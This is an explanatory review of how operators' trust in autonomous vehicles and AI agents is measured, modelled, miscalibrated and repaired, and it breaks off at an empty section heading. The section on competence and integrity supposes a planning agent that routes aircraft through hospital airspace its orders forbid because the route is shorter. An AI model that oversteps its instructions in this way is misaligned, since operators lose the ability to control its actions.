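# How trust between operators and autonomous teammates is built, miscalibrated and repaired

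## What trust in an autonomous teammate is and how it is scored

Human factors research, which combines psychology and engineering to study how people work with machines, has dealt with trust in automation since the 1970s. It studies operators, the people who direct, supervise or work with an autonomous system and can overrule it. These systems used to be mostly autopilots and plant controllers, but now also include robot vehicles and AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to act, for instance by running code or sending messages. The practical problem has hardly changed. An operator who relies on the system too much lets its mistakes through, while one who relies on it too little discards good work and spends time checking things that were fine.

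Suppose an operator directs six uncrewed vehicles around a harbour, some in the air and some on the water. An unknown boat enters a restricted channel, and a software agent shows her two plans for a closer look. Plan A, which the agent recommends, sends the two nearest aircraft and gets cameras over the boat in six minutes. Plan B sends a surface vehicle with radar and takes eleven minutes. She has just heard over the radio that fog is rolling in at the channel mouth, and she doesn't know whether the agent has that report. She has about half a minute to choose.

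### Trust, reliance and calibration

In ordinary speech, the word "trust" covers nearly everything that happens in that half minute. Researchers divide it into parts because one part can change without the others. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the operator's behaviour, in this case accepting Plan A or leaving the agent to launch it.

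An agent's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs and follows its instructions in a given situation. Jonker and Tielman, who study human-machine teams at Delft, count competence, willingness and external factors among the components of trustworthiness in context. Fog is one such external factor, so the same planner deserves more trust on a clear morning than on a foggy one.

Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Lee and See draw it as a graph with trustworthiness along the bottom and trust up the side. A well-calibrated operator is on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and undertrust, which they call distrust, below. They also define resolution as how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose the harbour agent is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 40% in fog, but the operator's confidence in it falls only from 75% to 65%. She looks well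 calibrated on average over a year with a lot of fog, although she undertrusts the agent in clear weather and overtrusts it in fog.

Trust can also lack specificity, Lee and See's term for how precisely it attaches to particular parts of a system. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people supervised four uncrewed aircraft, each with software that identified targets. In one condition, the software on one aircraft was right 70% of the time and the other three made no errors. Operators who received information about accuracy learned to trust the faulty aircraft less. But they also checked the three perfect aircraft more often than operators whose whole fleet was perfect, because the faulty one had lowered their trust in the rest.

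The standard terms for the behaviour that follows from bad calibration come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished the misuse of automation from its disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost whatever benefit these offered. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a job without regard to the effect on the people who still have to run it, so operators are not always to blame for misuse and disuse.

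Trust does not always lead to reliance, so a trust questionnaire can't by itself predict what operators will do. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the operator acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in her own skill all affect whether trust leads to reliance. The harbour operator might distrust the agent and still accept Plan A because two other alarms are sounding and she has no attention left for comparing plans. Or she might trust it and still steer by hand because engaging the automation takes longer than doing the job.

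Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested this on 17 US Army aviators. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on a simulator, handling four tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. The aviators could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. The automation was right 70% of the time in some trials and 90% in others. Neither the aviators' general propensity to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used it. Workload did predict whether they followed a prompt. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they complied and 15.9 when they didn't. They used the 90% automation no more than the 70% automation. With only 17 people, the study could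 have missed a modest link between trust and use, and five minutes may be too short to learn that the automation has become more reliable.

The wider literature also suggests that a trust score should not be read as a forecast of behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. When experimenters made an aid more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as actual use. An early study by Muir and Moray had found a strong positive correlation, with operators using the automation they trusted and taking over by hand when they didn't trust it. One study carries less weight than a review of many, and Lee and See's scheme allows for both results, because it treats trust as guiding reliance but not determining it.

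### Tool or teammate

Calling the harbour agent a teammate means more than calling it useful. An autonomous teammate here is a robot, vehicle or software system that chooses some of its own actions towards a goal it shares with the operator, rather than only doing a job somebody has marked out for it, as a tool does. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes the difference in terms of control. Team members don't have complete control over one another, so their coordination has to emerge from how they interact and can't be planned beforehand. The report therefore calls for directability, meaning that each side can influence what the other does, as well as explanation.

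Johnson and Vera (2019) cite a list of what makes a good member of a human team, which includes covering for colleagues, monitoring one another's performance, adapting, and sharing an understanding of the task. By that standard, the harbour agent is a limited teammate. It proposes plans, but it won't detect that the operator has missed a radio call, and it may not have information about the fog.

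Critics of the word worry about this gap. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) gives the example of a rescuer who imagines a search robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog. The robot runs a simple loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which doesn't involve loyalty. The National Academies committee objects instead that research on teams mostly assumes a shared goal. In fast-changing and hostile settings, goals diverge, and an operator may distrust an agent that performs well because it acts on more information than she has and appears to be working against her.

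Some evidence suggests that people treat machine and human partners differently when they hand over work. In an experiment that Lee and See recount, people ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another operator. The same controller did the work in both cases. Trust influenced the decision more when people thought they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that they felt they alone had final responsibility when using a machine, but shared it when working with a human partner. If so, the label "teammate" could do harm, since an operator who takes it literally might feel only partly responsible for what the agent does and check it less carefully. This is a guess that the experiment did not test. The word is still a usable description of how people and machines divide work, as long as it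 isn't taken to imply loyalty.

### Competence and integrity

A single trust score hides a difference between the dog and the robot. A handler trusts a dog to find people and also trusts it not to run off. Researchers who study trust between people have long distinguished between such kinds of trust. Lee and See adopt a division into ability (having the skills), integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts) and benevolence (meaning well). For automation, they replace these with performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Webb and Hunt use capability, predictability and integrity.

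Operators most need to distinguish competence from integrity. If the harbour agent sends aircraft into fog because it misjudged the visibility, it has failed in competence. If it sends them through hospital airspace that its orders forbid them to enter, because that route is two minutes shorter, it has failed in integrity, though the route may be excellent. Better route-finding would not prevent this second failure and might make it more likely.

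Lee and See had doubts about applying the moral side of trust to machines. They wrote that automation lacks intentionality, and that what looks like its good or bad will is really the intent of its designers. That was reasonable for an autopilot. It fits less well for a system that picks its own route to a goal, because such a system can break a rule that both its designers and its operator wanted it to keep. An operator can in principle count how often the system stays within its instructions, just as she counts good plans, without deciding whether it has intentions.

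### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Since trust is an attitude, the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. The aviators in the study by Ranes and colleagues filled in a 12-item checklist after every trial, rating statements of trust and distrust on a seven-point scale. Questionnaires are easy to administer and measure the attitude directly, but they interrupt the work or come after it, and people interpret them differently. Webb and Hunt point to research in which respondents understood the same words differently and had different ideas of what a robot is.

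Trust scales may also measure more than one thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) bases its finding on a statistical analysis of trust scales. The National Academies committee suspects that distrust is a separate attitude and not just the low end of trust. It notes that when a highly reliable system fails, people's trust ratings tend to split into two clusters, which an average would hide. People may also rate a system as trustworthy without intending to rely on it. de Visser and colleagues report that people who put moral questions to a talking robot or a web version of it, both running on a GPT language model, rated them highly for trustworthiness but had little intention of relying on them in future.

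Behavioural measures avoid that last problem. Experimenters can log how often an operator follows a recommendation, hands over a task she could do herself, overrides the machine, or hesitates before responding to it. In an earlier review for flight medicine, Ranes and colleagues rated behavioural measures the best of the available options. But a log of actions doesn't record the reasons for them. In their own experiment, aviators delegated resource management and tracking far more readily than communications or system monitoring, a difference that seems to reflect the tasks rather than trust. If the harbour operator picks Plan B, the log shows an override whether she distrusts the agent or just knows about the fog. The National Academies committee also observes that relying on a machine can be sensible when it is worse at the job than the operator, because it frees her for something more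 important.

Researchers have tried to measure trust continuously, without asking questions, by recording heart activity, gaze, pupil size and brain waves. de Visser and colleagues describe two electrical responses, recorded from the scalp, that differed depending on whether people were watching a reliable or an unreliable algorithm, but those people had no task of their own. Ranes and colleagues recorded heartbeat and eye movements but left them out of their analysis of trust, arguing that such signals follow arousal and so track stress better than trust. For example, an operator's pulse can rise when fog comes in, whatever she thinks of the agent. These measures also require someone to wear sensors.

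### Trust and movement

*Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024) looked for a sign of trust in how people and mobile robots move around together, which they do anyway. Twenty-two members of the public, most of whom had never worked with a robot, searched a space of about 200 square metres for damage to imaginary gas pipes. Each had two small wheeled rovers to help, one with a red flag and one with a blue flag. The person scanned codes at waist height and, when a code indicated damage, had to call a rover to inspect a second code near the floor. Two hidden experimenters drove the rovers, which were not in fact autonomous.

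Everything worked for half the participants, but for the other half the rovers did not answer calls between the third and sixth minutes. Afterwards, the interrupted group rated its trust at 60.5% on average and the other group at 81.1%, a statistically significant difference. The interrupted group's trust had fallen from 73.3% before the task, but that drop was not significant.

Ultrasound beacons on the rovers and on a hard hat tracked everyone's position, and 20 of the 22 tracks were usable. For the periods when a person and a rover were within two metres of each other, Webb and colleagues calculated cross-approximate entropy, which rises as the two series of speeds become less alike. They then compared how this measure and each person's trust score changed from before the interruption to after it. In the interrupted group, people whose speeds became less like the blue rover's also lost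 more trust (r = −0.65, p = 0.04). The correlation for the red rover was in the same direction but weaker (r = −0.42, p = 0.23), and the group with working communications showed no significant correlation for either rover.

This evidence is weak. Each correlation is based on ten people, and only one of the four passed the 5% threshold. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result nearly one time in five. The direction of cause is also unclear. Wariness may make people move less fluently around a robot, but Webb and colleagues point out that someone who has spent three minutes working alone may have lost the rhythm. Participants may also have lost trust in the radio link rather than in the rovers.

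The interviews are more persuasive on a smaller point, that the layout of the room gave participants a sense of having a teammate. Fourteen of the 22 chose which rover to call mainly by which was nearer. The two rovers were nearly identical, yet participants had favourites, and one described the nearby rover as "part of the team". Most had met the blue rover first because they set off anticlockwise, apparently because the practice codes lay that way. Webb and Hunt would nonetheless like to use movement as a live signal for managing trust during a mission, and it deserves a bigger trial because it requires nothing extra from the operator.

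### Scoring the decisions

None of these measures says whether the operator was right to rely on the machine. For that, researchers need to know which advice was good, and then they can borrow the arithmetic of signal detection theory, which grew up around the problem of picking out real signals on a noisy radar screen. It takes two numbers from the operator's record. H is the share of right advice that she accepted, and each such acceptance is a hit. F is the share of wrong advice that she accepted. When she overrules wrong advice, that is a correct rejection. From these come two scores:

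d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first score, d', measures sensitivity, which is how well the operator tells right advice from wrong. It is zero for an operator who accepts both at the same rate, whatever that rate is. The second score, c, measures bias, which is how readily the operator accepts advice of any kind. It is negative if she leans towards accepting and positive if she leans towards refusing.

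In an invented example, the harbour operator, A, receives a recommended plan from the agent on each of 100 missions, and 75 of the plans are right. She accepts 70 of the 75 right plans and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, so she makes 85 correct decisions, ten more than if she had accepted every plan. Her H is 70/75, or 0.93, and her F is 10/25, or 0.40. The corresponding z values are 1.50 and −0.25, which give a d' of about 1.75.

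Now somebody redesigns the screen to show the recommended plan in a bold frame with a confident sentence underneath, but adds no new information about the mission. Over the next 100 missions, A accepts 74 of the right plans and rejects only 8 of the wrong ones.

| | Original display | More persuasive display |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted (of 75) | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong plans rejected (of 25) | 15 | 8 |
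| Plans accepted in all | 80 | 91 |
| Correct decisions | 85 | 82 |
| H | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| d' | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| c | −0.62 | −1.34 |

A accepted 91 plans, up from 80, but her results got worse because four of the additional plans were right and seven were wrong. Her ability to tell a good plan from a bad one did not change. A team that judged its display by how many plans she accepted would call this a success.

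A's original bias of −0.62 was close to ideal. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the bias that yields the most correct decisions is the natural logarithm of (share of wrong advice ÷ share of right advice), divided by d'. Here that is ln(25/75) ÷ 1.75, or about −0.63. Any display that shifted her bias in either direction without giving her new information would therefore lead her to make fewer correct decisions.

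Mistakes seldom do equal damage. If accepting a wrong plan does three times the damage of rejecting a right one, A's first record totals 5 + (3 × 10) = 35 units of damage and her second 1 + (3 × 17) = 52. The bias that minimizes damage is zero. With that bias and her d' unchanged, she would accept about 61 of the right plans and 5 of the wrong ones, for a total of about 29 units. Yet she would be correct only 81 times, fewer than on either display, so a plain count of correct decisions can mislead as badly as a count of acceptances.

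The scores assume that the operator's impressions of right and wrong plans follow bell curves of equal width, which may not hold. They can also change sharply with a single decision when an acceptance rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. If A had accepted 73 right plans on the new display instead of 74, her d' would have been 1.46, and anyone comparing the columns might have concluded that the redesign had made her worse at telling right plans from wrong ones. If she had accepted all 75, the formula would have given no finite value. A d' based on a few dozen decisions needs a wide margin of error.

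In the harbour, A's sensitivity comes from the radio, which tells her about the fog when the agent may not know about it. The National Academies committee cites experiments in which good calibration did not improve joint performance. The explanation it cites for some of these results is that the person and the machine did well and badly on the same cases, so it made no difference which of them the operator relied on. Displays at higher transparency levels add the agent's reasons and expectations. They are meant to give A more information to judge with, and they can be tested by measuring whether d' rises.

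## How trust forms before and during a mission

The harbour operator already had some view of the agent before it showed her Plan A. In a 2015 review of research on trust in automation, Hoff and Bashir divided the sources of such a view into three. Dispositional trust is her general readiness to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the setting and on her own state, such as tiredness at the end of a long shift. Learned trust comes from what she knows about this particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes learned trust as having an initial part, which she has before using the agent, and a dynamic part, which forms as she uses it.

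### Reputation and training

Much of an operator's initial trust in an autonomous teammate is based on hearsay. *The Development of Overtrust* cites a literature review in which a robot's reputation, meaning what people know of its past performance, was among the strongest influences on trust. The National Academies committee also lists gossip as an influence.

A bad reputation can keep a machine out of use altogether. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, a robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations. It was fully operational, but malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, and soldiers never used it in the field. Other military robots never left their boxes, often because they had a bad reputation or looked too complicated. By contrast, one bomb disposal unit named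 its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it promotions and Purple Hearts. Undertrust that keeps a robot out of use is hard to correct because nobody gains the experience that might correct it, whereas an operator who starts out too trusting will see some of the machine's mistakes.

Training is a more deliberate way to shape first impressions, and aircrew do much of their training in simulators. Webb and Hunt recommend "trust priming", or teaching people before a mission how a robot makes decisions and where it is likely to fail. They cite Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who found that what people were told about a chatbot could change how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they judged it to be. That result supports priming, but it also suggests that a flattering briefing could make people trust a system more than they should. No one seems to know whether the training works best hours, days or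 weeks ahead.

### Swift trust

Emergency crews may get no such preparation. In 1996 Meyerson, Weick and Kramer wrote about "swift trust", the provisional trust that lets members of a temporary group start work before they know one another. Haring and colleagues later adapted the idea to robots and listed four ingredients: imported information (what people already know or assume about the robot or whoever supplied it), surface cues such as the robot's appearance, each person's tendency to trust, and the environment.

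Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, looked for these ingredients in the gas-pipe search described earlier. Fifteen of the 22 participants had no experience with robots, and the other seven had little. Yet those who would later lose contact with the rovers gave them fairly high trust ratings before the search began. They had watched a rover do its job once in a demonstration, so they had some evidence on which to base their trust.

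In the interviews, one participant reasoned that the university would not have brought people in if it thought the machine might fail. Another trusted the engineers and thought the rovers looked well made, like "little Mars Rovers". A third dismissed the same machines as toys. Some were sure that one rover was faster than the other, although the two had identical hardware and moved at similar speeds. First impressions like these are a weak guide to what a robot will do. The university's name, for instance, was decent evidence that someone had tested the rovers, but not that they would respond to a call four minutes in.

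When the rovers stopped answering for three minutes, participants kept messaging them. Over the whole task they sent about 18 messages to one rover and 17 to the other, compared with seven and five in the group with working communications. One participant first assumed that the signal had failed or the robot was busy, but began to question its integrity after three or four refusals. Others supposed the rovers had something more important to do. Ratings of the rovers' integrity and of whether they acted as part of the team changed for the worse compared with the other group. Some participants took the silence as selfishness, even though it looked like a communications fault and the tablet had displayed a warning of a possible communications problem. A crew that had known a robot for a year would have more experience to help them interpret its silence.

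### What the pooled studies found

Once the work starts, the operator can judge the teammate by what it does. Dozens of experiments have tested what then raises or lowers trust, and researchers have averaged their results in meta-analyses.

To average results from different questionnaires, researchers first convert each result into an effect size. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. A variant, g, corrects for small samples. Suppose one group of operators works with a good planner and another with a worse one, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100. An effect of 0.53 then means the group averages differ by about eight points. If the ratings follow bell curves, the average operator with the good planner reports a higher level of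 trust than 70% of the other group. But in a random pair with one operator from each group, the one with the worse planner would still report more trust about 35% of the time.

Other studies report a correlation, r, between trust and some factor. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in trust that is associated with that factor.

Hancock and colleagues collected 29 studies of trust in robots and could use 10 for correlations and 11 for experimental effects. Schaefer and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, widened the search to all kinds of automation and drew 164 experimental effects from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021) updated the robot analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots*. The 2021 correlations shown here come from Kalluri (2026), who reproduces them in *Agent-Based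 Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*.

| Factors | 2011, robots: d | 2011, robots: r | 2016, automation: g | 2016, automation: r | 2021, robots: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.34 | not given |
| The machine | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.60 (performance), 0.45 (other attributes) |
| The person | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.27 (ability), 0.22 (characteristics) |
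| The surroundings | 0.47 | 0.11 | too few studies | too few studies | 0.27 (team), 0.17 (task) |

Factors related to the machine rank first in nearly every column, and among these, performance matters more than looks or manner. This is reassuring because it means trust at least partly follows trustworthiness. The 2011 figures for people are close to worthless, however, because the experimental average of −0.02 combines two studies with effects of 0.01 and −0.88. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding from them that human characteristics don't matter.

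By 2016 the average experimental effects of human and machine factors on trust had become almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.53. The correlations from the same meta-analysis were much further apart, at 0.16 and 0.41, which correspond to about 3% and 17% of the variation in trust. One possible reason is that the size of an experimental effect depends on how much the experimenter varies the factor being tested. Comparing planners that are right 95% and 50% of the time will produce a bigger effect than comparing planners that are right 95% and 90% of the time, though both comparisons test reliability. So the similar experimental averages don't show that choosing the right operator matters as much as building a reliable machine.

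The categories also overlap. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the 2021 analysis counts satisfaction with the interaction as a human factor, but satisfaction surely depends on how well the robot performed. Kalluri also gives the number of studies as 69 in one place and 142 in another. The larger number is the sum of the counts for the six subcategories, so any study listed under several would be counted more than once.

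A more serious limit is that, as Hancock and colleagues noted, researchers nearly always measured trust with a questionnaire, once, after a single interaction. Longer studies are hard to run because volunteers come for one session, each condition needs enough of them for a fair comparison, and few workplaces would let an experimenter control how often a robot fails for six months. Participants in the rover search finished in under nine minutes on average. The pooled effects therefore describe early trust and can't show whether trust is rising in one operator and falling in another with the same score.

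### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, set out to follow trust from one task to the next. They wanted a model that agreed with three earlier findings: trust now depends on trust a moment ago, failures usually move it more than successes do, and it settles down with repeated use. They represented trust as a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The first stands for good experience with the machine and the second for bad. Expected trust is the mean of the curve:

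trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a separate fixed weight to b. Four numbers therefore describe a person: the starting values of a and b, and the two weights. The starting values represent everything that came before the mission, including disposition, gossip and training. Someone who starts at a = 2 and b = 2 has a trust of 0.5, and so does someone who starts at 20 and 20, but the second person needs far more evidence to change their trust in either direction.

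Suppose the harbour operator starts with a and b both at 2, and gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3. The agent's first ten plans work, so a rises to 12 and her trust to 12/14, or 0.86. The eleventh fails, which raises b to 5 and lowers her trust to 12/17, or 0.71. To get back to 0.86, she needs 18 more successes, which take her to 30/35.

Why 18, when a failure weighs only three times as much as a success? To restore the old ratio, a has to grow in proportion to b, and at a trust of 0.86 a is six times as large as b. In general,

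successes needed = (failure weight ÷ success weight) × trust ÷ (1 − trust)

Three successes offset one failure when trust is 0.5, but 57 are needed when trust is 0.95. The number needed doesn't depend on how long the operator has used the agent, though the size of the drop after a failure does. If she had reached 0.86 with a = 120 and b = 20, the same failure would have lowered her trust by less than 0.02 instead of 0.15.

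Over a long run the starting values wash out. If the agent is right a share r of the time, trust settles at

r × success weight ÷ (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the trust rating of the operator with weights of 1 and 3 settles at 0.75. This is undertrust if the rating is her estimate of how often the agent is right, but it may be quite reasonable if she is also allowing for bad plans doing more damage than good plans do good.

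In this model, the order of successes and failures does not affect the final level of trust, so a single failure leaves her trust the same after eleven missions whether it happened on the first or the eleventh. The model also uses a single tally for all conditions. Suppose the agent gets 100 plans right in clear weather, taking her trust to 102/104, or 0.98, and then gets four right and six wrong in fog. Her trust falls only to 106/126, or 0.84, although the agent is right just 40% of the time in fog. A real operator might notice the fog and keep a separate tally for it. Guo and Yang list the assumption of constant ability as a limitation.

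They tested the model on data from 39 people who had each worked with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones with a joystick and checked their images for threats, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. The drones' alerts were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, which took about an hour in total.

For each person, Guo and Yang estimated the four numbers from the other 38 people's records, then adjusted them using that person's first ten ratings. They then predicted the remaining ratings, with a new rating supplied every tenth trial. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models, ARMAV and Optimo, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. For most people, the fitted weight was larger for failures than for successes.

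An error of seven points is good, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. Optimo normally also uses the operator's behaviour, such as when she intervenes, but Guo and Yang removed that input so that all three models would use only the drones' record. Neither of the other models simply assumed that trust stays where the person last reported it, a prediction that would be hard to beat for anyone whose trust has settled. Guo and Yang's model also depends on fresh ratings. Its error rose to 8.5 points when these came every 25 trials instead of every ten, and busy operators may not want to give ratings even that often.

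The model predicted some people's trust poorly. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types by how far their trust ratings strayed from the predictions and how low the ratings were. "Bayesian decision makers" behaved much as the model expects, partly by definition, since a good fit put them in that group. "Oscillators" gave ratings that swung up and down in ways the drones' record didn't explain. "Disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout, and four participants did so almost without a break. A disbeliever's rating carries almost no information about the drones, so a system that adapted to it would be adapting to the person's temperament. Guo and Yang suggest that a general propensity to trust machines may explain the types, but they didn't test this.

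The set-up suited the model better than most work would, because each alert was either right or wrong and the model assumes that people find out which straight away. In the harbour, the operator may never learn whether Plan B would have been better.

### A simulated team

Researchers can study trust over longer periods than most experiments allow by simulating the people as well as the robots. Kalluri's program simulates up to ten agents, some human and some robot, that move around a grid and work on tasks. Each simulated human has a trust score from 0 to 100 that rises and falls with the outcomes they observe and with what the robots communicate. A run covers about 33 hours of simulated work, far longer than nearly any laboratory session.

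Kalluri checked the program against the 2021 meta-analysis by varying eight factors and correlating each with trust. Four of the eight correlations fell within the published margins of error. The program's correlation for reliability was 0.59, against 0.60 in the meta-analysis, but its correlation for the operator's length of experience was 0.06, against 0.22. The program ranked the factors in roughly the same order as the meta-analysis, with a rank correlation of 0.833. This was not an independent test, because Kalluri had also used the meta-analysis to set how fast trust rises and how much more a failure counts than a success.

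In Kalluri's comparison of scenarios, trust ended highest, at 73, in teams whose robots were 40% reliable and whose tasks succeeded a third of the time. It ended lowest, at 38, in teams with 90% reliable robots and the best results. This ranking mostly preserves the one at the start, when trust was set at 70 for the first teams and 20 for the second. Trust rose by 3 points with the less reliable robots and by 18 with the more reliable ones. Kalluri nevertheless presents the result as evidence that trust can diverge from performance, and as a warning about overtrust.

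It is still surprising that trust in the unreliable robots rose at all. With the weights from the harbour example, Guo and Yang's formula would bring trust in a 40% reliable robot to 0.18 and trust in a 90% reliable one to 0.75, whatever the starting level. Kalluri's explanation is that the simulated robots had other ways of building and repairing trust, and these outweighed the failures. In the simulation, frequent communication raised trust considerably but hardly affected task success. Kalluri also suggests that openness and communication let the low-trust teams work so well, but the reliability of their robots is enough to explain it. In the simulation's sensitivity tests, reliability accounted for 93% of the variation in task success, and such social factors for no more than 3%.

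No human took part in this simulation, so the overtrust it produced is a hypothesis about how people behave. Simulations are useful for finding the consequences of a set of rules, including ones their author didn't foresee, over longer periods than volunteers would tolerate, but they can't establish that people follow those rules. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving people a talkative, unreliable robot for a few days and asking them each morning how much they trusted it.

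### How trust spreads in larger teams

The harbour operator also hears from colleagues. If the night shift tells her that the agent sent two aircraft the wrong way, she may trust it less without having seen anything herself. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the Beta model to cover this kind of indirect experience. When a colleague reports more trust in a machine than she has, the report adds to her a. When the colleague reports less, it adds to her b. The amount is

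weight × her trust in the colleague × the gap between the two ratings

Just after the failed plan, her a is 12 and her b is 5, so her trust in the agent is 0.71. A colleague then rates the agent at 0.3. If her trust in that colleague is 0.8 and the weight is 10, b grows by about 3.2 and her trust in the agent falls to 0.59. If her trust in the colleague is only 0.2, her trust in the agent falls to 0.67.

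Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people working with two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, the two people were randomly assigned a drone each. Both checked ten locations for threats, with three seconds for each, and saw how many times they and the drone had been right. They rated their own drone, shared the rating with their partner, and then rated the partner's drone and the partner. The model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse. When the model left out indirect experience, the errors were 0.085 and 0.107.

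Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the fuller model has two extra parameters for each person and drone, and Guo and colleagues scored it on the same ratings they used to fit it. A cut of a quarter to a third is still large enough to suggest that people used what their partners told them. They had good reason to, since the partner's rating was their only information about the other drone in that session and the pair shared a bonus. The model assumes that colleagues report honestly. It also gives no weight to agreement, so a person becomes no more certain when a colleague confirms exactly what she already thinks.

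Operators' trust in one machine can also affect their trust in others. For example, one faulty aircraft lowered operators' trust in the rest of the fleet. Participants in the rover search likewise saw their two rovers partly as a single system.

Two people and two drones make a small team, and the National Academies committee wants studies of teams of three to eight members, teams of teams, and whole networks. Webb and Hunt propose that software could estimate trust between members who have never worked together. If A trusts B and B trusts C, then A will probably trust C, and the estimate could be added to A's own model as evidence. But B's trust in C may have come from A in the first place. Unless the software tracks where each opinion started, A's model could count one lucky mission as several successes because reports of it came back through different teammates.

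## How seeing the teammate fail changes trust

Experimenters who make machines fail on purpose have found that the same error can reduce an operator's trust a lot or hardly at all, depending on when it happens, how much harm it does, how easy the task looked and what the operator already knew about the machine. Guo and Yang's model leaves out these differences and gives every failure the same weight.

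### Early and late failures

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot in scenarios so difficult that they had to use its autonomy, and made the robot unreliable at different points. The periods of unreliability changed people's trust, as well as how often and when they switched between modes. But trust depended more on the participants' own actions than on the robot's performance.

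In a 2013 follow-up by some of the same researchers, the robot either worked well throughout or became unreliable early, midway or late in the run. Operators reported their trust both during and after the run. Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from middle or late ones. This early loss of trust did not show up in the questionnaire at the end.

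After an early failure, trust has the rest of the run to recover, but the operator also trusts the robot less during that time. Guo and Yang's model would predict much the same. The harbour operator's trust ends at the same level whether the robot's only failure in eleven missions comes first or last, but it averages 0.55 over the eleven if the failure comes first and 0.76 if it comes last.

Trust can be slow to recover after a failure. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Software diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once the student agreed. In one group, the software's first diagnosis was wrong. That group's trust fell sharply and returned to its earlier level only after about 20 correct diagnoses over two hours, when it was still lower than the trust of students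 who had seen no failure. A second failure at the end reduced trust less than the first.

### Errors that look easy

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested how people respond when a machine fails at something they find easy. Participants looked for targets with an imperfect automated aid. In the first of two studies, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. People who had seen it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. They also performed worse overall.

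Losing trust in a teammate after an obvious error makes sense when the teammate is human, since someone who can't add probably can't do calculus. But what is hard for a machine often differs from what is hard for a person. Suppose an aid is right about 80 of 100 difficult images and an operator working alone is right about 60. She would get 80 right by following the aid throughout, but could expect only 70 if she ignored it on a random half because it had missed something obvious earlier. The obvious error itself need not have affected her results, because she could see that the aid was wrong.

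In one experiment, the kind of error a robot made also affected how reliable people thought it was. Slips, where the robot botches a step, and lapses, where it forgets one, greatly reduced its perceived reliability. Mistakes, where it has the wrong plan, reduced it the least.

Harm may have a more lasting effect. In one experiment, people helped a grocery-packing robot about 81% of the time when it failed, but 60% of the time if they had already seen it damage property or threaten to hurt someone. Helping a robot isn't the same as trusting it, though, and some of the people who didn't help may just have wanted to keep their distance.

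Many of these experiments include only a few failures. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, point out that nobody clearly understands how repeated failures combine to affect trust when some ruin the task and others hardly matter.

### Misses and false alarms

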